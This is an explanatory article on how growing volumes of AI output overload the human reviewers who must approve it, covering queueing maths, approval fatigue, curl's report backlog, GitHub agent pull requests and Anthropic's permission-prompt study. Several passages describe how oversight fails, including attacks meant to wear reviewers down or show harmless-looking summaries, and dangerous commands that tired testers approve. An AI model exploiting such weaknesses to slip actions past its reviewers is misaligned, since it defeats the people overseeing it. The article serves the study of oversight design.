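# Reviewer overload in human-in-the-loop AI workflows and the fallback to automatic approval

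## Human review of AI output and why volume strains it

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) require an authorised person to approve what a system produces, such as a benefit decision, a piece of code or a report, before it takes effect. They rely on this check because AI systems make mistakes that testing beforehand does not reveal, and because a person can answer for a decision in a way that software cannot. Lawmakers also rely on it, in rules such as the EU AI Act. But an AI system can usually produce work much faster than a person can examine it.

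### A case at the approval gate

In 2026 Nevada's employment agency was preparing to use a Google tool for appeals of unemployment benefit decisions. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) and The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describe the steps. A state referee holds a hearing by video. The tool compares the transcript and case documents with earlier cases and with state and federal law, then drafts a ruling. The referee checks the draft's findings and the law it cites, and must sign the ruling before it goes out.

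An approval gate is the point where the draft waits for that signature. Gates elsewhere work in much the same way. The system proposes something, the reviewer sees the proposal with some of its context and approves, rejects or changes it, and the organisation logs the decision. How much context the reviewer looks at matters a good deal. During testing, Nevada's tool sometimes cited the wrong state law or failed to draw on all the documents in an appeal (the agency says it has fixed both faults). A referee who knows the law could catch the first mistake by reading the draft, but would have to open the file to catch the second.

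A person is "in the loop" if the system needs their approval before anything takes effect, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in or reverse the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "human in the loop" more broadly, for anyone who takes an active part in a system's operation, including people who give feedback or label data. The narrower sense is more useful for questions of volume, since a queue forms only where work has to wait for someone.

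The same person can move between the two positions within an hour. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who work with coding agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks with tools. The developers set limits before the agent started, worked out a plan with it, monitored it as it ran and reviewed the result afterwards. A developer who monitors a running agent and interrupts it when something looks wrong is on the loop. A developer who reviews the result afterwards is in the loop if the code cannot go into the product without their approval. If the code is already in the product, the developer is on the loop, because the review can only undo any damage.

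Gates also differ in how much work they require from the reviewer. Some coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, stop for permission before they run a command, so the developer judges short requests in quick succession. Nevada's agency expects a referee to need 10 to 30 minutes for each draft ruling. An engineer who reviews a pull request (a proposed set of changes to shared code) has to work out what the changes are for and what else they might break. An expert who checks an AI-written report has a similar job, often with no single correct answer to compare the text with.

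### Producing is cheap and checking is not

*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) points out that training a model is expensive, but producing another output can then cost close to nothing. Checking that output still takes someone's time. Nevada officials say the tool could issue a ruling in five minutes, so one copy running continuously could draft twelve an hour, while one referee could check between two and six. A second copy of the tool is easy to run, but a second referee needs a salary and some knowledge of benefits law.

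*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes this in terms of two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result rises with the time it takes to find out whether the work is good, and with the price of scarce expertise. The paper predicts that firms will use unverified work rather than slow down to let reviewers catch up, because the saving is immediate and the risk is hidden.

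How quickly the checked share of output shrinks as volume grows depends on how much of the checking software can do. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which software can do 20% of the checking and reviewers have time for half of the rest, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the volume of output doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, they can cover only a quarter of their part, and the checked share drops to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%. If software could do all of the checking, the share would stay at 100% whatever the volume. The calculation does not estimate how many errors are in the unchecked part, and there may be few.

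Software developers felt the imbalance early. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large company where staff have wide access to AI tools. Among those who could compare their work with the time before AI-written code, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said easier. Sixty percent said oversized changes had become more common, and 13% said less common. One developer complained in an interview that managers expect AI speed while the time for code review is "not factored into anything". These are self-reports from a single company, so they are decent evidence of strain on reviewers but much weaker evidence of how many errors got through.

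### How much review a given staff can do

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the limit as an inequality. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the reviewer time that one output needs at the required depth, and C the reviewer time available. Proper review of everything is possible only if

V × L ≤ C.

Review capacity, C, is measured here in hours. Suppose an office receives 200 AI-written reports a week and each needs half an hour of review, for a total of 100 hours. If the reviewers have only 90 hours between them, either one report in ten goes unread or the average report gets 27 minutes. Nobody would notice the difference at first. But if the volume doubles, the average falls to 13.5 minutes.

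Less time per case lowers the detection rate, the share of wrong or dangerous cases that the reviewer stops. Naito points to patent offices, where examiners whose promotion left them fewer hours per application searched less, granted more patents and granted weaker ones. As volume grows, missed errors therefore increase both because there are more errors and because reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose 1,000 outputs a month contain 50 errors, and reviewers catch 80% of them. They stop 40 and miss 10. If volume doubles and the detection rate falls to 50%, there are 100 errors, and reviewers stop 50 and miss 50. Missed errors have risen fivefold, but the organisation has records only of the errors it caught, which rose by a quarter.

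Naito also argues, more ambitiously, that a review load growing by a fixed percentage each year must eventually overtake capacity that grows by a fixed amount, and that hiring only delays this. With load growing at 30% a year and capacity otherwise flat, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by about 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes capping the load admitted to review and setting a higher hurdle for submitters who send in many or very long documents.

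The inequality is close to plain accounting, but the growth argument is easier to dispute. Naito presents it as theory without calibration and restricts it to fields where errors do serious harm, no mechanical check exists, a person or organisation answers for the result and anyone may submit. Patent offices fit that description. Applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month, and the trade press connected the jump with AI-assisted drafting, but one month's surge is weak evidence for steady compound growth. Nevada's appeals do not fit, since their number depends on how many people contest a decision and not on how fast a tool can draft rulings. A company that runs its own coding agents is in between, because it can choose to run fewer of them but bought them to get more done.

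Even if better models make fewer mistakes, the need for checking may not fall, because volume can grow too. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the error rate, and harmful approvals still rise by half. This result depends on volume growing faster than accuracy improves, which may or may not happen in a given field. Accuracy also relieves only part of the reviewer's work. Someone still has to establish whether a passage reports a fact or offers an opinion, and someone has to act on every output that passes.

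### When an approval stops being a check

Besides lacking time, reviewers may be too tired or trusting to use the time they have. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, calls the resulting failure "oversight saturation". It arises when AI agents are too fast and too numerous for the people nominally in charge to examine their actions, and each additional agent adds to the load.

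Automation bias and approval fatigue cause many of the failures in human review. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough independent checking. A referee with this bias reads the draft ruling, finds it sensible and stops forming a separate view of the case. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many similar approval requests, until the reviewer clicks "approve" by reflex. A reviewer can have either problem without the other, because automation bias comes from misplaced trust, while fatigue can affect someone who trusts the system very little but has already answered eighty requests that day.

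Both can end in nominal review, where a human approval is recorded without an examination that could have changed the result. Co-workers sometimes push reviewers towards it. One developer told Newman and colleagues that people in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review". A nominal approval looks the same as a real one in the log, so Reid and colleagues warn that saturation can be present long before any visible failure. They advise organisations to set a maximum load for each reviewer and, when the queue exceeds it, to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers.

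An approval rate of 98% does not by itself show that a reviewer is approving cases without reading them. Consider two referees who each receive 100 draft rulings and approve 98. The first referee's tool gets two rulings wrong, and the referee catches both, for a detection rate of 100%. The second referee's tool gets ten wrong, and the referee catches only two, for a detection rate of 20%, so eight wrong rulings go out to claimants. Distinguishing between the two referees requires knowing how many drafts were wrong to begin with.

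The same difficulty affects Nevada's contract with Google, which requires a 90% success rate. The Nevada Independent explains that a ruling counts as a success if state workers judge it to be correct. If those workers rely on the draft without checking it carefully, the tool will seem more accurate than it is. A falling rate of disagreement is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the tool has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking. A more direct test is to place a case with a known error, called a seeded case, among the others and see whether the reviewer catches it.

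### From control rooms to AI agents

The worry is much older than AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants and flight decks, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the machinery and take over when it failed. Skills fade without use, so the operator is out of practice just when the situation probably calls for more skill than usual. Even a motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. And if engineers installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no clear basis for judging its decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

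Bainbridge's operator was on the loop and had too little to do, while the overloaded reviewer at an approval gate has too much. But both have to stay alert for rare problems when nearly everything they see is fine.

Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". The user wants a task finished but must also check how the agent does it by reviewing a long stream of plans, tool calls and approval requests. Frequent use wears down the critical thinking and expertise needed for this checking. The researchers also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train later models on them, tired reviewers' quick approvals will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make later reviews even shallower.

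This is a position paper, and its evidence is uneven. Research on automation bias goes back decades, but the evidence that AI use erodes people's abilities is newer and less direct. It includes developers' accounts of their own experience and an early study of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows a lasting decline in professional reviewers' abilities, though both are compatible with one.

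Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to weigh, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a plan. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because a reviewer needs attention and judgement to use an explanation, and a fluent one can make the reviewer trust the output more than is warranted.

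If Mitchell and colleagues are right, hiring more reviewers would supply the hours that Naito's inequality requires, but each reviewer would still lose skill and attention by doing the work. They therefore want organisations to rotate reviewers between tasks, enforce breaks and have reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, all of which would reduce the hours available for review.

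## How a review backlog forms and grows

A gate that every case must pass is a queue, and the mathematics of queues describes how it fills. The arrival rate is the number of cases that reach the gate in a given time. The time per review is how long a reviewer spends on an average case. With the number of reviewers and the hours each can work, these determine utilisation, the volume arriving for review divided by review capacity:

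utilisation = (cases per day × time per review) ÷ (reviewers × productive hours per day).

Some AI systems decide clear cases themselves and send only the doubtful ones to people. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) calculates how many cases reach reviewers in such systems by multiplying the total volume by the escalation rate, the share of cases sent for human review. A system that handles 1,000 cases a day and escalates 30% of them adds 300 cases a day to the review queue.

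The queue is stable only if utilisation stays below 1. Above 1, the backlog grows without limit. Even below 1, cases sometimes have to wait, for a reason that is easy to see in the rule Naito uses to track a backlog from one period to the next:

next backlog = max(0, backlog + work arriving − capacity).

The backlog cannot fall below zero, so reviewers who run out of cases on a quiet morning cannot use the spare time to get ahead for a busy afternoon.

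In a stable queue, the average number of cases waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait. This relationship, known as Little's law, holds whatever the pattern of arrivals. A manager who typically finds 300 cases waiting, with 600 arriving daily, can therefore calculate that the average wait is half a day without timing any cases.

### Waits lengthen before capacity runs out

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard queueing formula to people who check AI output. They treat the whole team as a single server and assume that cases arrive independently at random times. The average wait before a review starts is then

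wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × s.

Here ρ is utilisation and s is the average time the team takes to clear one case. The term c² measures how much review times vary. It is 0 if every review takes equally long and 1 if the standard deviation equals the mean.

The wait climbs steeply with utilisation, ρ, because of the factor ρ/(1 − ρ), which equals 1 at 50% utilisation, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. When several cases arrive close together, the team can clear the backlog only with its spare capacity, and raising utilisation from 80% to 90% halves that capacity.

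### From 600 cases a day to 900

Suppose an office receives 600 AI-prepared cases a day, and each takes 4 minutes to review. Eight reviewers with 6 productive hours each have 48 hours in total, enough for 720 cases, so utilisation is 83%. Together they finish a case every half minute on average. If c² is 1, the formula gives an average wait of 5 × 1 × 0.5, or 2.5 minutes.

At 700 cases a day the average wait would settle at 17.5 minutes. At 715 it would be 71.5 minutes, although the office could still, on paper, handle five more cases. (Treating eight reviewers as one very fast one overstates the wait somewhat at moderate utilisation, but hardly at all near capacity.)

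Now volume rises to 900 cases a day, which puts utilisation at 125%. The office clears only 720, so the backlog grows by 180 cases a day and the wait keeps getting longer. After 20 working days, 3,600 cases are waiting, and a new case at the back of the line waits five working days for its review. A manager who looks only at output would see an improvement, because the reviewers now complete 720 cases a day, up from 600.

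Even if volume dropped back to 600 cases a day on day 21, the backlog would take another 30 working days to clear, because the reviewers could work through only 120 old cases a day. To keep pace with 900 cases a day without hiring, they would have to cut each review from 4 minutes to 3.2.

### What makes real queues worse

The office's figures are based on a steady flow of similar cases and a full team. If one of the eight reviewers is away, capacity falls to 630 cases a day and utilisation at the original volume rises to 95%. If two are away, utilisation rises to 111% and the backlog grows by 60 cases a day.

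Longer or more complicated output has the same effect. If the average review takes 5 minutes instead of 4, the full team can handle only 576 cases and falls behind at the original volume of 600. Naito cites a study of more than 200,000 European patent applications in which those with more claims took longer to examine. Increases in volume and review time multiply, so if volume grows by 50% and review time by 25%, the workload grows by 87.5%.

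If reviewers reject a fifth of the cases they see, and the AI system revises and resubmits every rejected case, the 600 original cases require 600 ÷ 0.8, or 750, reviews a day. Resubmissions alone therefore push the office past its limit of 720. Strict reviewing lengthens the queue, while lenient reviewing shortens it, at least until missed mistakes lead to complaints.

Bartolucci and Vivo model those later repairs. In their main example, which uses illustrative numbers, a person needs an hour to do a task by hand. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that later takes the same team more than two hours to fix, on average. AI therefore cuts the average time per task to 51 minutes, but it can still lengthen the queue because task times vary more, and under the formula more variation means longer waits. With one new task every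 two hours, the average wait is 33 minutes if people do everything by hand and 42 minutes with AI. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, the wait is shorter with AI, because the manual team is close to its limit and the time saved matters more.

Items for review also tend to arrive in bursts. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes a calculation by the security company Contrast Security about an AI scan of one large business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, which would take 1,780 hours to review at half an hour each.

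Cases that depend on each other can also delay each other. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) describes a team at Google that tried to split a very large pull request into smaller ones. The first could not go in without the second, which needed the third, which was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. Meanwhile, other developers changed the same files, which created conflicts that someone had to resolve. By the end of the week, the main version of the code was broken. This is one engineer's account, published by a company that sells AI coding tools, though it does not make such tools look good.

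### Five responses, and the ones nobody chooses

An organisation in the example office's position can hire, slow the intake, send fewer cases to reviewers, review faster or let cases through.

| Response | What it takes at 900 cases a day | Does someone have to decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Hire | Two more reviewers to stop the growth, and more to clear the backlog | Yes |
| Slow the intake | Admit at most 720 cases a day | Yes |
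| Send fewer cases to review | Escalate at most 80% of cases | Yes |
| Review faster | Cut each review to 3.2 minutes | No |
| Let cases through | Pass 180 cases a day unexamined | For a rule or time limit, yes; for nominal review, no |

Hiring reviewers costs money and takes time, and slowing the intake gives up some of the output the organisation bought the system to get. Sending fewer cases to review requires someone to decide which cases can go unreviewed. Each option needs someone with the authority to accept a visible drawback. If nobody does, the backlog grows until the reviewers respond on their own, either by working longer hours or by spending less time on each case, which usually means catching fewer errors.

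Bartolucci and Vivo show that checking less can even be a rational choice. Their reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and examines it only if that probability is above

threshold = θ/(κK).

K is the loss from an error that escapes review, and κ is how quickly checking removes the risk of such an error. θ is the value of the reviewer's time, measured by the delay to everything else in the queue. As the queue gets longer, both θ and the threshold rise.

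In one calculation, risky drafts become more common and take longer to check, so the queue grows and the threshold for review rises from a 10.6% chance of error to 32.9%. The reviewer would have checked a draft with a 25% chance of being wrong before the change but skips it afterwards, even though there are now more bad drafts. This result assumes that the reviewer can judge risk at a glance and cares about delay as well as errors. An organisation that forbids skipping would instead get longer queues, or reviewers who skip without admitting it.

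### The curl project

The best-documented backlog of 2025 and 2026 is at curl, a free tool and code library for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Outsiders report suspected security flaws, and a small team has to assess every report before the project accepts it as a vulnerability and publishes a fix. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and current leader, has written about the queue almost every week.

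From 2019 curl ran a bug bounty, which paid rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities. It produced 87 of them and cost more than $100,000. Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that somewhat more than 15% of reports used to be real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5% in 2025. He blamed invented reports written with AI, worse work by human reporters and people more eager to find fault than to help. In January 2026 seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, and none described a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026).

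The project had already tried smaller remedies, according to LWN, a news site about free software. Reporters had to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. The project also banned some reporters, but they could open a new account the next day. So curl removed the incentive by ending the bounty on January 31. Stenberg also considered charging a small fee for each report, but thought it would be a burden to run and would put off some people with real findings.

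The flow of reports to curl dropped at first. Then, from about March, a different kind of report began to arrive, also made with AI but mostly accurate. By April the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back at 15–16%, according to *Nödrop*, an article in the Swedish electronics publication Elektroniktidningen. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that unless the team dealt with reports about as fast as they arrived, "the backlog just grows".

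Better reports did not reduce the team's work, because a credible report takes hours or days to assess, while an obviously invented one can be closed quickly. A confirmed report also needs a fix and a public advisory. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) complains that every report is now hundreds of lines long and often repeats itself. He adds that the project cannot discard reports made with AI because some describe real flaws, and ignoring those would leave users exposed.

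Reports to curl arrived at a very uneven rate. On one public holiday in May, curl received 18 in 24 hours, as many as it used to get in two months, according to Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week*, of May 18, 2026. It received about ten a day during part of October, but only eight in one week of November. A team large enough to handle the average rate would still have fallen behind in May and October.

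At first, the maintainers handled the extra work in their own time. Stenberg already worked 50-hour weeks plus late evenings, and in May he was working more than ever, which led his wife to raise concerns. Other work also had to wait, and a second, unplanned queue of pull requests grew. In *Daniel's week* of June 5, 2026, he apologised because security reports had kept him from reviewing them.

The project then closed its report intake for all of July, except for customers with paid support (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). The maintainers rested and caught up on some neglected work, and no emergency occurred. People could still find flaws during the pause, and Stenberg (2026, *What the bliss taught us*) expected that saved-up reports, many of them duplicates, might arrive together in August. It is impossible to say whether the pause contributed to the October surge, since AI tools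 were also improving.

In October curl moved all reports of low or medium severity, more than 90% of the total, from a private system to its public issue tracker. The move was meant to let more people share the work, though Stenberg (2026) admits in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that it does not reduce the work per report. It also lets attackers read about minor flaws before a fix is out. Dismissing low-severity reports would not have worked, because another body in the international system for cataloguing vulnerabilities could register them anyway. Curl also limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, because AI-aided code changes had started to pile up too (*Daniel's week*, October 24, 2026).

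Curl had signed up for a free scanning service run by Anthropic, and on November 5 it received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg passed them to the team over several days to soften the impact. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that five were vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Two weeks later, eleven of the bugs were still open. *Daniel's week* of December 5, 2026, records that when another 25 findings arrived in early December, the team put them off until after its next release.

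Sharing the work seems to have helped. More people contributed code in 2026 than in any earlier year, and volunteers now pick up many of the public reports. They also send in pull requests, which Stenberg has to review. The number of people fixing bugs has grown faster than the number who can approve the fixes.

Curl is far better known than most projects, and during the bounty its volume of reports rose sharply while the volume at comparable projects stayed mostly flat. But by spring 2026, the maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, had told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

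### Agent-written code on GitHub

Curl's team has accepted nothing without assessing it first, so its overload is visible as a backlog. On GitHub, the largest site for shared code, many projects let developers merge a change (add it to the main version) without waiting for a review, so reviewers there can be overloaded without a backlog forming.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in fairly popular projects and found that 61% had received no review. Of the rest, 59% had been reviewed only by other AI agents, so a person took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests.

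Much of this apparent collapse in human review comes from which projects are in the sample. Duma and colleagues also compared agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects, and found that 29% of the agents' pull requests had no review, against 35% of the human ones. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of each group. People's comments differed more. About a quarter of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human work. A person might give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or without reading it at all.

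Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked only at merged pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of those written by agents had had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written code. This decline is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which rising volume leads to less review. Developers may have learned that they could not trust agents' code without reading it, or agents may have spread to projects with stricter rules.

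Agents' pull requests still go through several times faster than human ones and attract less discussion, even per line of code. In 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work; the corresponding figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if they are in effect the author. Agarwal and colleagues present both readings as defensible. They also cite another study that followed individual reviewers, who approved more and commented less over time.

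Much of the variation in the published figures comes from differences in definitions. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 merged or rejected agent-written pull requests in more popular projects. Only 1,249 of them, or 11%, had no human comment. Leaving a comment is easier than writing a formal review, and a project with many followers is more likely to have someone who will comment.

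None of these studies measured how busy the reviewers were, so they cannot show that overload caused the missing reviews. A review may be missing because the developer works alone or because a one-line change didn't need one. A quick merge could mean that the change was small and clean or that the reviewer barely looked. The best evidence that reviewers are under strain still comes from surveying them, as Newman and colleagues did.

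## What overload does to a reviewer's judgement

The GitHub studies could not measure how carefully anyone examined the code. Hospitals and psychology laboratories have long had cases with known answers, or at least exact records of what each person did, so much of the best evidence on overload comes from studies there that did not involve AI.

That evidence suggests that people under load spend less time on each case, respond less to repeated requests, overlook rare errors, and defer to a machine that is usually right. Adding reviewers would allow more time for each case, but it would not make errors less rare or the machine less persuasive.

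### Working faster

Queueing formulas usually treat the time per case as fixed. *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2009) tested that assumption on patient transport and on heart and chest surgery at a large American teaching hospital. Across 17,000 trips between departments, which lasted 13 minutes on average, a 20% rise in load made trips about 3% faster. In surgery, which had 2,740 admissions between 2003 and 2006, a 10% rise in load shortened the average stay of nearly 13 days by about 20%.

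The two jobs differ in how much of the work staff can skip. A transporter can walk faster but still has to cover the whole route, while a ward short of beds can send a patient home early. The surgical unit apparently did this when it was busy, and early discharge was associated with a slightly higher death rate after patients left.

An approval gate is more like the ward, since nothing prevents a reviewer from stopping after the first page. In the example office, keeping up with 900 cases a day required cutting the time for each review by a fifth. If reviewers responded to load only as strongly as the transporters did, a 50% rise in volume would make them about 7% faster, and the office would still fall behind. To cut review time by a fifth, they would probably have to skip part of the check.

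The extra speed also doesn't last. Transporters slowed down after several hours of unusually high load. In the surgical unit, a week at 1% above the average load added about six hours to a patient's stay, and a 10% increase in this overwork was associated with a 2% increase in the risk of death. *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, a later study of several hospitals, found a point beyond which staff can no longer compensate for a high workload by working harder, and patients' stays get longer again. If reviewers behave the same way, the time per review will start to rise when the backlog is already at its worst.

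These are correlations. Kc and Terwiesch adjusted for how ill the patients were, but a death on a ward can have many causes besides a hurried decision. The patent examiners Naito describes are more like people who review AI output, because their whole job is to accept or reject applications.

### Repeated requests

Electronic health records interrupt clinicians with reminders, such as that a vaccine is due, and warnings about drug interactions and allergies. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed three and a half years of these alerts at a network of primary care clinics in and around New York. The 112 clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug warnings. A typical clinician accepted about one reminder in five and almost none of the drug warnings.

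Ancker and colleagues tested whether clinicians ignore alerts because they grow used to them or because they receive more than they can sort through, many of them useless. The results favour the second explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share that repeated an earlier reminder for the same patient. When the researchers followed six new reminders over time, acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one. That reminder was for the flu vaccine, which many patients had probably received elsewhere by late in the season.

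Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer alerts either. This result counts against citing the study as proof that busy people stop paying attention. But the study measured workload crudely, by the number of patients seen in a year, which is a poor guide to how rushed a clinician is on a particular afternoon.

Other research does find an effect of familiarity or volume. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. According to a review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, British nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than ten. Some of the evidence on nurses is self-reported, and busier wards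 may differ in other ways.

None of this shows that the clinicians made worse decisions. Doctors often have good reasons to override an alert, and Ancker and colleagues could not check which of the more than a million responses were mistakes.

Clinicians in the study dismissed 88% of the repeats of a reminder they had dismissed the first time, and 52% of the repeats of one they had first accepted. People seem to settle a question once and then reuse the answer. At an approval gate, this is sensible when a coding agent asks for the thirtieth time whether it may run the same tests, but dangerous if the thirtieth command looks like the others and deletes something.

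An attacker could exploit this habit. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or to show them harmless-looking summaries. Anthropic and Perplexity, which sell AI agents, have both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

### Rare errors

Most of what a good AI system sends to a reviewer is fine, which can make the rare mistakes harder to catch. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures, somewhat like airport staff looking for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

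In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff asked whether people who miss a tool that rarely appears fail to see it or see it just after pressing the key for "not there". They gave half of their 20 volunteers a key that reversed the previous answer.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Tools missed, no correction possible | Tools missed, correction possible |
|---|---|---|
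| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the misses were therefore hasty responses. After hundreds of pictures without a tool, people answered before they had finished looking, and some noticed the tool just after answering. A reviewer can't take back an approval if the command runs immediately, but a gate that held each approved command for a few seconds would give the reviewer a chance to cancel it.

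Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty key presses could explain missed tumours, because a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. They also pointed to a laboratory study in which rarity had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) then tested radiologists at work by slipping 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of a breast screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, knowing that they were in a study, they missed 12%.

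The two conditions differed in setting as well as in how rare cancer was, since one was a clinic and the other a laboratory. But the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory, so at least those seven were visible to a radiologist who expected to find cancers.

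Rarity changes what a reviewer is worth as an AI system improves. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 outputs and miss errors at the same rates as Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers who could not correct themselves. If 10% of the outputs are wrong, the reviewers stop 81 errors and miss 19. If a better system is wrong only 2% of the time, they stop about 14 and miss 6. Fewer errors get through, so the better system is still an improvement, but the organisation now pays for the same hours of review to stop 14 errors instead of 81. (Finding a flaw in a legal argument is not much like spotting a hammer, so the actual numbers could be quite different.)

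Slowing people down has a poor record as a remedy. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several attempts that did not remove the effect, including forcing a delay before each answer, filming the participants and showing them which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at. People may not use the extra time to search. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute misses of rare targets mainly to wandering attention.

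Becker and colleagues had more success with extra pictures known to contain a target. They scattered 50 among 250 ordinary pictures and told participants afterwards where the target was. Participants found more of the real targets, apparently because targets no longer seemed so rare. But with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra pictures. Seeded cases might therefore improve detection as well as measure it, but mainly for errors that resemble the seeded ones. If the agency in Nevada seeded wrong citations, its referees would probably get better at catching wrong citations but not at noticing a document that the tool had ignored.

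### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Anthropic tested how people respond to a coding agent's permission prompts in a study described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

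The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, which uses an automated classifier to decide whether each command may run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, and subtraction gives the remaining figures.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

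If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command, and either could have stopped it, they would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier caught by itself.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, and the evidence is valuable because other work on fatigue at approval gates, such as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), relies on models of tired reviewers. But fatigue explains only a small part of why testers missed so many commands. Even early in a session, about five in six dangerous commands got through. If testers had stayed that alert throughout, their overall rate would have been 17% instead of 13.6%.

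The decline itself is also open to question. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people at different points rather than tracking the same people as they tire. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through quickly from the start. Randomly timing the planted command would reduce this problem, but Anthropic does not say whether it did so. With one command per person, it is also unclear whether a careful minority would catch nearly everything or everyone would catch about one in seven. If there is a careful minority, an organisation could select them as reviewers.

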